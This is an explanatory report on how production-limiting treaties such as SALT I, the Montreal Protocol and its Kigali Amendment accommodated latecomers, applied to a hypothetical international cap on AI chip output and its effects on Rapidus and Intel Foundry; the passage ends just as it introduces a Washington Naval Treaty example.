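# Special Treatment for Latecomers in Treaties That Limit Production, and What It Would Mean for Rapidus and Intel Foundry

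## What is a production freeze, and why do latecomers object to it?

A supply-limiting treaty is an agreement between states that caps how much of something they may produce, hold or release. Governments have written such treaties for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for greenhouse gases and for nuclear weapons. The simplest cap is a freeze, which limits each producer to its level in a chosen year or period. This suits existing producers but not latecomers, which are states or firms that produced little or nothing in that period but plan to grow.

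Latecomers have often asked for special terms and often got them. The same argument would probably arise if states agreed on an AI chip output cap, an international limit on how many AI chips, or how many of the silicon wafers they come from, factories may make each year. No such cap exists, but a few researchers have proposed one, and a freeze without special terms would put two chipmakers at a disadvantage. Rapidus is a Japanese company founded in 2022, with government backing, to make cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido. Intel Foundry is the manufacturing business of the American chipmaker Intel. It makes Intel's own processors and sells its services to other chip designers.

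### How a freeze works

Negotiators first choose a baseline, the past or future output from which they calculate each producer's limit. A single year is easy to look up but may include a strike or a recession, so an average over several years is often fairer. A past period also has the advantage that producers can no longer change their output, whereas a future one gives them all a reason to run their plants hard until it ends. Somebody then has to measure each producer's output in a unit that all sides accept, such as tonnes, missile launchers or wafers, and each government has to hold its own firms to their limits.

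SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on AI. Both countries had large arsenals by then, and a freeze is easiest to accept when both parties have already built up what it limits.

Now suppose that one of two producers is still growing. The large producer makes 95 units a year and has no plans to expand, while the small one makes 5 and plans to make 20. A freeze at current output takes nothing from the large producer, but the small one gives up 15 units, three quarters of its planned output. Its market share stays at 5 percent for as long as the treaty lasts, instead of rising to about 17 percent (20 units out of 115).

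A freeze does more harm if the small producer has already paid for a new plant. Suppose the plant costs 100 a year to own, however much it produces. That is 5 per unit if it makes 20 units, but 20 per unit if the freeze holds it to 5. Meanwhile, if demand keeps growing and supply cannot, the price rises, and the large producer sells 19 of every 20 units at the higher price. Although the same rule applies to both, the large producer may well profit from it and the small one may go bankrupt.

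Existing producers can reasonably reply that they have workers and working factories, while the latecomer has only a plan. If a treaty gave credit for plans, everyone would announce them. A later cut also hurts the large producer more in absolute terms: a 20 percent reduction from the baseline takes 19 units of output from it and only 1 from its small rival. Past output is therefore a defensible baseline as well as a convenient one, since inspectors can check it. The latecomer objects that its share depends entirely on the baseline date, and that a date a few years earlier or later would have produced a quite different "fair" share.

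### Five ways to ease a freeze

Negotiators who want latecomers to sign have five main tools.

The mildest form of special treatment is a grace period, a fixed delay before a party must obey limits that already bind others. Its value depends on which baseline sets the latecomer's limit when the delay ends. If the baseline is its output in the last years of the delay, the latecomer keeps what it has built, but if the original baseline still applies, it must shrink back to where it started, and a sensible investor would not have built the plant.

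A growth allowance is permission to produce more than the baseline, up to a stated amount or for a stated time. Unlike a grace period, it can cap the latecomer's production from the first day.

A construction allowance is narrower, letting a producer count only the output of plants that were under construction or under contract when the parties agreed the freeze. This addresses the objection that plans are easy to invent, because a building site or a signed contract is harder to fake. A latecomer that was still raising money at that point would not benefit.

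A treaty can also make room for latecomers within the cap. It can hold back a share of the total, called a new-entrant reserve, for producers that start later. If the rules let producers trade their limits, a latecomer can instead buy quota from an existing producer, at whatever price the seller can get.

Finally, the other parties can pay the latecomer for the production it gives up, or promise to supply it with the product. This may satisfy a country that wanted the goods, but it will not satisfy one that wanted the industry for its jobs, skills and independence from foreign suppliers.

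Applied to the two producers above, with invented but typical amounts, the rules come out as follows.

| Rule | Small producer may make | Large producer may make | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain freeze | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Grace period, while it lasts | 20, if it can build in time | 95 | 115 |
| Growth allowance of 10 | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| Construction allowance for a half-built plant of 8 | 13 | 95 | 108 |
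| New-entrant reserve of 10, drawn from the large producer | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Purchase of 10 units of quota | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Assured supply of 15 units | 5 | 95, of which 15 go to the small producer's customers | 100 |

The last column shows the problem. The total is the sum of the individual limits, so each extra unit allowed to the latecomer either raises the total or lowers another producer's limit. Raising the total weakens the treaty, since the parties presumably had a reason for the cap. Lowering existing producers' limits gives them a reason to stay out of the treaty. Payment and assured supply leave the output figures unchanged but shift the burden to whoever funds the payment or to the customers who would otherwise have bought those 15 units.

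The difficulty of the choice depends mostly on the latecomer's size. If the world total is 100 units, a latecomer that goes from 5 units to 20 adds 15 percent to it, while one that goes from half a unit to 2 adds only 1.5 percent, which the other parties can more easily allow.

### The AI chip case

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processors of the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

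Each AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to them supply the data. Nvidia designs its logic dies and orders them from a foundry, a business that makes chips designed by other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, which are then cut into dies and joined to the memory in a later factory step.

Very few companies can do this work. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. The inputs are just as concentrated. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap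 and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

Long construction times and fear of losses limit the supply of chips. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so its owner must guess demand that far ahead. Wrong guesses have put companies out of business. CNAS counts more than 20 significant makers of computer memory in the 1990s and three main ones today. The world is now short of chips because TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI took off. By May 2026, customers had booked TSMC's capacity for its newest generation of chips through 2028.

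So the imaginary 95 and 5 are close to the real proportions. Unlike in the imaginary case, though, the large producer is growing too. TSMC plans five more factories in Arizona in addition to the one it already runs there, and it would lose a great deal of future business under a freeze. But it would still have full factories and high prices, while a foundry that had built factories for customers it was no longer allowed to serve would have neither.

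People who want limits on AI chips mostly worry about the AI that the chips make possible. Scher and colleagues think that AI much smarter than humans, built with anything like current methods, could lead to human extinction, and they want states to stop its development until researchers know how to make it safe. Chips are a convenient place to intervene because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they are specialized and made in only a handful of factories. Many people in the industry also worry about the speed of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it.

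However, few of the detailed plans would limit how many chips get made. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two. Most of the others would track chips after they leave the factory. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) set out a more recent plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It concerns only how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other uses.

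*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the plainest case for a cap. It proposes ceilings on the output of high-performance chips, partly to give regulators time to catch up. Under an international agreement, countries or blocs (it mentions the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, and chipmakers would need licences to produce above set thresholds. The proposal is modelled on OPEC, the oil producers' group, and on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to projected legitimate use. A quota based on projected need, like the DEA's, can make room for a new factory in a way that a quota based on last year's output cannot. The proposal contains no formula for dividing the world total between countries.

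It also leaves open whether a factory counts toward the country where it stands or the country of the firm that owns it. This would matter a lot to Intel because, if factories count by location, TSMC's Arizona output would be part of the American baseline, and Intel would have to compete with TSMC for shares of the American quota.

MIRI's draft, from November 2025, is the fullest published text of a treaty in this area, with fifteen articles and over fifty pages, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Article VI allows chip production to continue rather than freezing it, and inspectors follow each new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data centre. Production halts only at factories where such tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, and it may resume once the treaty's technical body accepts the arrangements. In its notes to the draft, MIRI adds that states could ban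 all production of new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, but it prefers to let production continue because of the benefits it expects from the chips' use.

One paragraph in the draft could lead to an output cap. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, may limit total annual production of AI chips. The purpose is to prevent breakout, in which a country builds up a capability while inside a treaty and then leaves to use it without limits. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Scher and colleagues do not specify a baseline for the limits or a way to share them out, so a latecomer could not tell from the text whether it would get any of that expansion. The matching article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has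 no such paragraph.

Checking compliance with a cap looks easier than agreeing on one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site factory inspections as one option, for example to confirm that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. Such inspections are at least plausible, since there are so few plants to visit.

Governments have shown little interest in such limits. President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Later that month he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions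 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report on these agreements mentions a limit on chip output. Washington restricts which chips China may buy, but those export controls leave TSMC free to make as many chips as it can.

The latecomer's objection has come up in AI diplomacy. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Chinese experts interviewed by Qi (2026) for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, went further and described the American debate about slowing down as an attempt to contain China and preserve US dominance. Both sources concern an objection from a rival power, whereas with Rapidus and Intel the objection would come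 from Japan and the United States, two of the countries that Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to hand out the quotas.

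## How did the Montreal Protocol let developing countries grow before they had to cut?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. It first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used to cool refrigerators and make foam, and halons, used to put out fires. Developed countries made nearly all of these chemicals. In 1986 they made about 1,016,000 tonnes of CFCs, while the seven developing countries with comparable figures made about 44,000, according to the *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001) from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. These tonnages give more weight to chemicals that do more harm to ozone.

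A plain freeze at 1986 levels would have kept that ratio at about 23 to 1. The negotiators instead gave developing countries a ten-year grace period and, more unusually, a baseline that would be measured in later years. China, India and others could build up their industries first and have their limits calculated from the larger output.

### The terms of Article 5

The special terms are in Article 5 of the treaty, and countries that qualify for them are called Article 5 countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* gives the current text. To qualify, a state had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year. It could meet the consumption limit on the day it joined or at any later time before 1 January 1999. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so chemicals that a country made and exported did not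 count toward the limit.

An Article 5 country could then wait ten years before meeting the limits that already applied to developed countries. Developed countries' freeze on CFCs began on 1 July 1989, so developing countries' freeze began on 1 July 1999, as India Environment Portal's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* (1999) reported. After the freeze, developing countries had to reduce production and use gradually and end both by 2010.

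While it waited, the country had to keep its consumption under 0.3 kilograms per person, the same limit it had to meet to qualify.

When the delay ended, the country's baseline was its average annual consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Production had its own baseline, calculated the same way.

A country of 100 million people that used 5,000 tonnes in 1986 would have a ceiling of 30,000 tonnes a year, or 0.3 kilograms per person. Its limit in 1999 would depend on how much its use had grown by the mid-1990s.

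| Path | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | Limit from July 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Steady growth | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Growth to the ceiling | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

With a 1986 baseline, all three would have had to return to 5,000 tonnes in 1999.

The words "whichever is the lower" matter only for production, because during the delay a country's consumption could not lawfully exceed 0.3 kilograms per person, but its production could. Suppose the same country made 40,000 tonnes and exported 15,000 in each of the three years. Its consumption of 25,000 tonnes would have been legal, but its production baseline would have been 30,000 tonnes instead of 40,000.

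The ceiling was so high for very large countries that it hardly mattered. China had about 1.27 billion people in 1999, so its ceiling was 380,000 tonnes a year, more than the roughly 306,000 tonnes of CFCs that the United States, the largest user, consumed in 1986. China used only about a sixth of its ceiling in 1999 and never came near it, so its baseline was the real limit.

### The incentive to expand

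Like any baseline based on future years, the 1995–97 baseline gave countries an incentive to produce more, and governments knew the dates well ahead. Each extra tonne produced in 1997 raised the three-year average by a third of a tonne, which raised the limit by the same amount in every year of the freeze.

This incentive was weakened by the expense of new plants and by the fact that any CFC plant would have to close or switch to another product by 2010. The temptation to inflate a baseline is stronger under a treaty that caps output permanently, because a high baseline is then valuable every year rather than only for the few years before a ban.

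China's figures are worth checking for padding. According to IndexMundi's *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons*, which reproduces UN data, Chinese consumption rose every year from about 41,800 tonnes in 1990 to 75,300 in 1995, the first baseline year. It then fell to 47,100 in 1996 and was 51,100 in 1997. The high 1995 figure helped China by raising the three-year average to 57,800 tonnes, 18 percent more than the average of 1996 and 1997 alone.

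But a government trying to inflate its baseline would be unlikely to have let consumption drop by 37 percent in the middle of the baseline period. Economic growth could also explain the steady rise before 1995, since the Chinese economy was expanding by about 12 percent a year and refrigerators were among its fastest-growing products. The rule rewarded expansion, but these figures do not show that it caused China to expand.

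### What happened to production

Early reports that suggested the extra growth was trivial covered only a small part of the developing world's CFC consumption. The Indian magazine Down To Earth put that consumption at 18,791 tonnes in 1986 and 26,193 in 1990, a rise of 39 percent. The increase equalled about 2 percent of the cut that industrialized countries made over the same period. These figures left out India and China, which had only just joined. Later returns from 107 Article 5 countries put the 1986 total at about 139,000 tonnes.

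The later data are better and show a larger but still modest effect. Between 1986 and 1999, CFC production in the seven Article 5 countries with comparable figures rose by 119 percent, to about 97,000 tonnes, while production in developed countries fell by 95 percent, to about 50,000 tonnes. The seven countries added between five and six tonnes for every 100 that developed countries stopped making.

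Much of the new production replaced imports. Consumption in Article 5 countries averaged about 160,000 tonnes in the baseline years, but by 1999 it had fallen below its 1986 level, even though production had doubled. The treaty gave these countries time to use more CFCs, and some used that time mainly to become manufacturers.

China is the main example. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) reports that China imported 40 percent of the CFCs it used in 1991 and 5 percent in 1997. By 1997 it made 34 percent of the world's ozone-depleting substances, more than any other country. The paper attributes this partly to growing demand in China and partly to industrialized countries phasing out the main halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996. China's exports, mostly to South-East Asia, grew after these phase-outs.

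China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996 but met the freeze in 1999. India also met the freeze, from a very different position.

| CFCs, tonnes | Production baseline | Production in 1999 | Consumption baseline | Consumption in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 47,004 | 44,739 | 57,819 | 42,983 |
| India | 22,632 | 22,499 | 6,681 | 4,143 |
| Brazil | 10,182 | 11,286 | 10,526 | 11,612 |
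| Argentina | 2,745 | 3,101 | 4,697 | 4,316 |
| All Article 5 countries with data | 108,548 | 97,358 | 159,727 | 121,357 |
| Developed countries with data (baseline 1986) | 1,016,228 | 49,842 | 923,448 | 24,390 |

India exported about four fifths of the CFCs it made in 1999. Its consumption was far below its consumption limit, but its production was within 1 percent of its production limit. If the negotiators had capped only consumption, the freeze would not have held back India's factories.

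Smaller countries complied less consistently. Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (September 1999) reported that many developing countries had yet to reach the freeze level. The Secretariat later found that 23 of the 111 Article 5 countries with data consumed more CFCs in 1999 than their baselines. These countries did not necessarily violate the freeze, because it covered only the second half of the year. Brazil, for instance, was over its baseline for the calendar year but well under it for the twelve months from July.

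Most of the 23 were small users whose consumption had risen sharply late, even by the standards of Article 5 countries. Niger used 58 tonnes against a baseline of 32, and Bangladesh 801 against 580. Moving the baseline from 1986 to 1995–97 helped countries that grew in between, but a country that began to industrialize in 1998 could still complain that its baseline predated its growth.

The original treaty included the grace period, but that was not enough to bring in China and India, the two countries that mattered most. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China's chemical ministry feared for its CFC producers, most of which were newly founded, and its planning commission expected the treaty to hold back economic growth. China and India had bargaining power because both could have increased their output enormously outside the treaty. China ratified in 1991, after the other parties had agreed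 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' compliance costs. The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members gave China another reason to join.

### Extra production for "basic domestic needs"

Most developing countries had no CFC factory, so a right to keep using CFCs until 2010 would have helped them little if their foreign suppliers had closed in 1996. The Protocol therefore let developed countries exceed their own production limits to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries. Such a promise of supply can persuade a country not to build its own plant. An Article 5 country that could not buy enough during the delay could notify the Secretariat, and the other parties then had to consider the matter at their next meeting.

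*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its amended form, allowed producers to make an extra 10 percent of their 1986 output in the early years. The allowance rose to 15 percent for halons and several other chemicals once developed countries had to stop producing for themselves. According to the European Commission (1998), the European Union ended CFC production by January 1995, a year early, but kept an exemption for developing countries' needs.

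These percentages were generous because the 1986 baseline was so large. Ten percent of what developed countries made in 1986 is about 102,000 tonnes of CFCs, and 15 percent is about 152,000. In 1999, Article 5 countries consumed only about 24,000 tonnes more than they made. The rule would have let developed countries supply far more than that shortfall, though they actually produced far less than the maximum.

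Cheap CFCs were a problem for the treaty as well as for rival producers. In a written answer in Hansard (2003), the British minister Michael Meacher warned that oversupply could make CFCs cheaper than the alternatives. Refrigerator makers in developing countries would then have less reason to switch, and their governments would find it harder to meet their consumption limits.

The extra production was also hard to police, because whether a tonne was legal depended on who bought it. In 1999 the Netherlands made 15,721 tonnes of CFCs, but its reported production for Article 5 countries accounted for only 68 percent of that. Worldwide, reported CFC exports exceeded reported imports by 30 percent. Careless bookkeeping may explain some of the gap, but inspectors could hardly confirm where the exports had gone.

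The European Community proposed in 1999 to reduce the allowance gradually, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Nineteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*. Later that year in Beijing, governments agreed a package of controls that edie, an environmental news service, describes as based on an EU proposal. The amended rules set each producer's CFC allowance at its actual average output for basic domestic needs in 1995–97, instead of a percentage of 1986 output. The allowance then fell to 80 percent of that average in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010, when Article 5 countries had to stop using CFCs themselves.

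Governments based the new baseline on years that had already passed, so no producer could raise its share by exporting more. The new baseline also removed a large amount of permitted output that nobody was using. The change probably helped producers in China and India, since developed countries had been competing with them for the same customers. In 1999 Article 5 countries accounted for 90 percent of the world's CFC imports but only 43 percent of its exports.

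### The Kigali Amendment

As CFCs disappeared, manufacturers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. Production of HCFCs in Article 5 countries more than quadrupled between 1989 and 1999. The parties limited HCFCs too, and again based developing countries' limits on output in future years. These countries had to freeze production in 2013 at their average for 2009 and 2010, and must cut it to zero by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment and a few special uses.

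Many manufacturers then switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties met in Kigali and extended the Protocol to HFCs. World consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year at the time, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

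The Kigali Amendment split the Article 5 countries into two groups. Most of them, including China, are in Group 1. Group 2 consists of ten hot countries in South Asia and the Middle East, among them India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the HFC average | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Addition to the average | 65 percent of the HCFC baseline | 65 percent of the HCFC baseline |
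| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut, to 90 percent | 2029 | 2032 |
| Last cut | to 20 percent in 2045 | to 15 percent in 2047 |

The official reason for the split is that some substitutes for HFCs work less well in very hot places, so countries there expected to need more time. In *Growing Apart*, Yang (2023) gives a more commercial explanation, based on interviews and observation of negotiations. China's producers of HFCs and air conditioners sold much of their output abroad and had to adapt to foreign rules anyway. India's producers sold mainly at home, in a market that was still largely untapped, and gained little from moving early. The two governments had negotiated together since the Protocol began, but they joined different groups at Kigali. Yang calls the result the first environmental agreement to set different obligations for groups of developing countries and let each country choose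 its group.

The 65 percent in the table is an explicit growth allowance. Suppose a country's HFC production averaged 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020–22, and its HCFC baseline was also 40 million tonnes. Its limit is the 40 million tonnes of HFCs plus 65 percent of the HCFC baseline, or 26 million, for a total of 66 million. The country can therefore raise HFC production 65 percent above its 2020–22 average and still comply with the "freeze".

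The addition makes sense because HFCs were replacing HCFCs. From 2020 to 2024, an Article 5 country could still make and use HCFCs up to 65 percent of its HCFC baseline, the same amount it may add to its HFC limit. A country that was slow to switch would have made few HFCs in 2020–22, so a baseline counting only HFCs would have left it with a low limit. The allowance in effect lets it move its remaining HCFC business to HFCs. Developed countries had received a similar allowance earlier, when their HCFC baseline included 2.8 percent of their old CFC consumption.

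This design also limits, but does not remove, the reward for padding the baseline. The HCFC part depends on output in 2009 and 2010, which nobody could change by 2016, but countries could still raise the HFC part. For a country in Group 1, each extra tonne produced in 2022 added a third of a tonne to the baseline, and so about five and a half tonnes to the total the country may produce from 2024 to 2044.

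World output and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's note of October 2026. In Article 5 countries, both had already fallen in 2023. An earlier draft of the Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) places these countries' peak in 2022 and calls the early decline "a significant achievement" because it came before any of their obligations began.

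The peak came in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, so producers may have been running their plants hard to earn a larger limit and then eased off. Better substitutes, or customers working through stocks, could also explain the decline, and the totals alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. India is in Group 2, whose baseline period ends in December 2026. If its output drops in 2027, a year before the freeze, it will look more likely that producers raised output to earn larger limits.

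Almost all Group 1 countries have met the freeze, according to the Secretariat. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counted 14 countries whose latest reported consumption was above their baseline, out of 122 with the necessary data (EIA, 2025). The number of real violations is probably smaller, because some of those reports were for 2023, before the freeze began, and a few countries have since corrected mistakes in their baseline data.

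### The dispute over leaving Article 5 status

South Korea, Singapore and Qatar are all Article 5 countries. Critics take this as proof that the Protocol never withdraws special treatment, however rich the recipient becomes. The text partly supports this view. The test of 0.3 kilograms per person applied only until 1 January 1999, and Article 5 has no later income or output test for removing a country. It also doesn't define "developing country".

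In the early years the classification did change, though mostly in the other direction. Down To Earth reported in the early 1990s that Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates counted as industrialized because they used more than 0.3 kilograms per person, and that a decision on South Korea was pending. By 2001 the Secretariat listed Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and South Korea as Article 5 countries. The rules allowed a developing country to qualify by bringing its consumption below the threshold at any time before 1999. This gave countries a sensible incentive to cut, but it also let some fairly rich countries qualify just before the deadline.

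A country could leave Article 5 status in two ways that did not depend on growing rich. Malta and Cyprus gave it up after joining the European Union in 2004. Under a 1994 decision, countries with only temporary Article 5 status could also lose it if they failed to report their data.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that Article 5 status only delays the limits. South Korea had to give up CFCs by 2010 like every other Article 5 country, so classifying a country too generously allows extra emissions only until the deadline. This defense is weaker for HFCs, because their timetable runs to the 2040s and ends in a small permanent allowance instead of zero.

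A better defence is that reclassification would be too abrupt. Since 2024 most developed countries have had to keep their HFC consumption 40 percent below baseline, while Group 1 countries may stay at 100 percent of theirs until the end of 2028. A country that changed category in 2026 would have to cut by about 40 percent at once, depending on how the parties recalculated its baseline. Companies that had built plants under the old timetable would reasonably feel cheated. No government would volunteer for this, and the other parties are unlikely to force it on one because they usually decide by consensus.

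Solidarity among developing countries has also protected the category. Yang notes that before Kigali they had avoided setting different obligations among themselves, except for recognized categories such as the least developed countries and small islands, because they did not want to set a precedent. Kigali gave developing countries different deadlines but did not group them by wealth. Qatar, one of the richest countries per person, is in the group with the later deadlines, while much poorer countries in Africa froze their HFC consumption in 2024.

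The parties could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing in 1987 on an exit rule, such as one moving countries above a certain income to the stricter timetable in steps over ten years. The rule would have been easier to negotiate before anyone knew which countries it would apply to.

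## What happened to plants already under construction when a freeze began?

Developed countries got no grace period under the Montreal Protocol, and a freeze at 1986 levels was awkward for any country with a half-built plant. The plant had made nothing in 1986, so it added nothing to the baseline. Its owner could start it up only if the country produced less elsewhere.

In practice that would probably have meant closing an older plant. Robert Reinstein negotiated the treaty's production limits for the United States. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, he said that companies do not run chemical plants below about 70 percent of capacity. When total output has to fall, they close one plant and run the others nearly full.

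The negotiators addressed this in Article 2(6), which gave developed countries an allowance for plants under construction. The article names no country, but *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a Los Angeles Times report on the treaty's adoption, counted it among the "loopholes" and said it would let the Soviet Union finish the CFC plants it was building.

### The terms of Article 2(6)

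A country outside Article 5 could add a new plant's output to its 1986 production and calculate its limits from the total. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* attaches several conditions to this allowance, each of which prevents a different kind of abuse.

The plant had to be under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the treaty. This cutoff excluded factories ordered in response to the final text, but not those a government ordered earlier because it expected a freeze. Negotiators had met in Geneva that April, which left plenty of time to sign contracts.

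For that reason, national legislation also had to provide for the plant before 1 January 1987. A law takes longer to pass than a contract does to sign and is much harder to backdate. The condition happened to suit the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986–90 was a law and covered new factories, whereas American and Japanese chemical companies built plants without asking their legislatures.

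The country then had to complete the plant by 31 December 1990. Without a deadline, a government could have used an abandoned building site to claim future output for years, leaving the final size of the baseline unknown. The date was also the last day of the Soviet five-year plan, which the drafters almost certainly had in mind when they wrote the clause.

The extra production also could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person, which kept out most of the countries that might have wanted it. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) gives consumption figures for 1986 that work out at about 1.3 kilograms of CFCs per person for the United States, 1.1 for Japan and 1.0 for the European Community, all well over the limit before any new plant opened. Of the nine developed producers in the report, counting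 the Community as one, only the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and South Africa were under the limit.

Finally, a country had to notify the Secretariat by the time it made the addition, so it could not exceed its limit and then look for a qualifying plant.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows that governments later extended Article 2(6) to a second list of chemicals without changing its dates. A company that started building a plant for one of those chemicals in 1988 therefore could not use the clause, even though no treaty limited the chemical at the time.

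### The export loophole

The consumption ceiling did not count exports, so a country could build a plant, export everything it made and stay under the ceiling. Exports to another member did little harm because they counted toward the importer's limit. But countries outside the treaty had no limit, so anything sent there would have added to world use.

UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) acknowledged that this "could appear to be a loophole". The executive director argued that it was not one, because a country that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose, which here was to reduce the world's use of these chemicals. Experts from member and non-member governments had accepted this argument at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988. Soviet experts attended, according to UNEP. The Soviet Union formally accepted the treaty two weeks later,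 presumably knowing how narrowly the others read the clause.

The members adopted the same reading at their first meeting, in May 1989. UNEP's *Decision I/12G* records their agreement that no part of the treaty allows extra production for export to non-members. The decision mattered most for the first four years, because from 1993 the treaty's accounting rules would have closed the gap anyway by no longer letting countries subtract exports to non-members from their consumption figures.

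It also states that the treaty's freeze and cuts "do not allow any increase of such production" under Article 2(6). Taken literally, this would make the allowance useless. The members more likely meant that a country could correct its 1986 figure once, for plants that met the conditions, and that the freeze and later cuts then applied to the corrected figure.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union had some bargaining power because it accounted for about 11 percent of the world's consumption of CFCs and halons. About a week before the signing, the United States proposed a stricter rule for bringing the treaty into force. The rule would have given a potential veto to any country that made at least 10 percent of the world's CFCs, including the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*.

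The final rule was easier to meet. It required at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. By the end of 1988, the members accounted for 83 percent. Without the Soviet Union, they would have accounted for roughly 72 percent, only slightly more than the treaty needed to take effect.

Reinstein remembered the Soviet delegates as "pretty quiet" and mainly concerned with keeping halons for fire extinguishers in military aircraft. If he was right, letting the Soviet Union finish its CFC plants was probably a small concession for bringing a tenth of the world market into the treaty.

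It is uncertain how much production these plants added, because the Soviet baseline was unclear. When the Secretariat asked for 1986 data, the Soviet Union sent its 1990 consumption figures, which were 121,784 tonnes of CFCs and 5,100 tonnes of halons. The Secretariat entered them as 1986 data, with a note that "clarification is required".

This may have been simple confusion. But 1990 was also the last year in which a new plant could qualify, so Soviet officials may have thought their 1990 figures were the enlarged baseline that Article 2(6) allowed. That baseline would have been too high, because it would also have included any growth since 1986 at plants already running. Calculating a construction allowance requires a separate figure for each new plant, not just a national total.

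The ceiling at least limited the possible damage. With about 280 million people, the Soviet Union could use the allowance only if it consumed no more than 140,000 tonnes a year. Its reported CFC figure was about 18,000 tonnes below that, a gap equal to about 1.5 percent of world consumption in 1986. The gap was smaller if halons counted toward the same ceiling.

Later cuts made the allowance even less valuable. Under the original treaty, countries had to cut CFCs to half the baseline by mid-1999 and could then stay at that level, so a qualifying plant would have raised its country's limit permanently. But the members soon tightened the timetable to a quarter of the baseline in 1994 and zero in 1996, apart from essential uses and supplies to developing countries. A plant that opened at the end of 1990 therefore added its full output to the limit for three years and a quarter of it for two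 more. The total was three and a half years of production, which is a poor return on a chemical plant.

### The battleship Mutsu

The Soviet exception did not lead the other large producers to demand plants of their own, but an exception in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did lead other signatories to make similar demands for ships.

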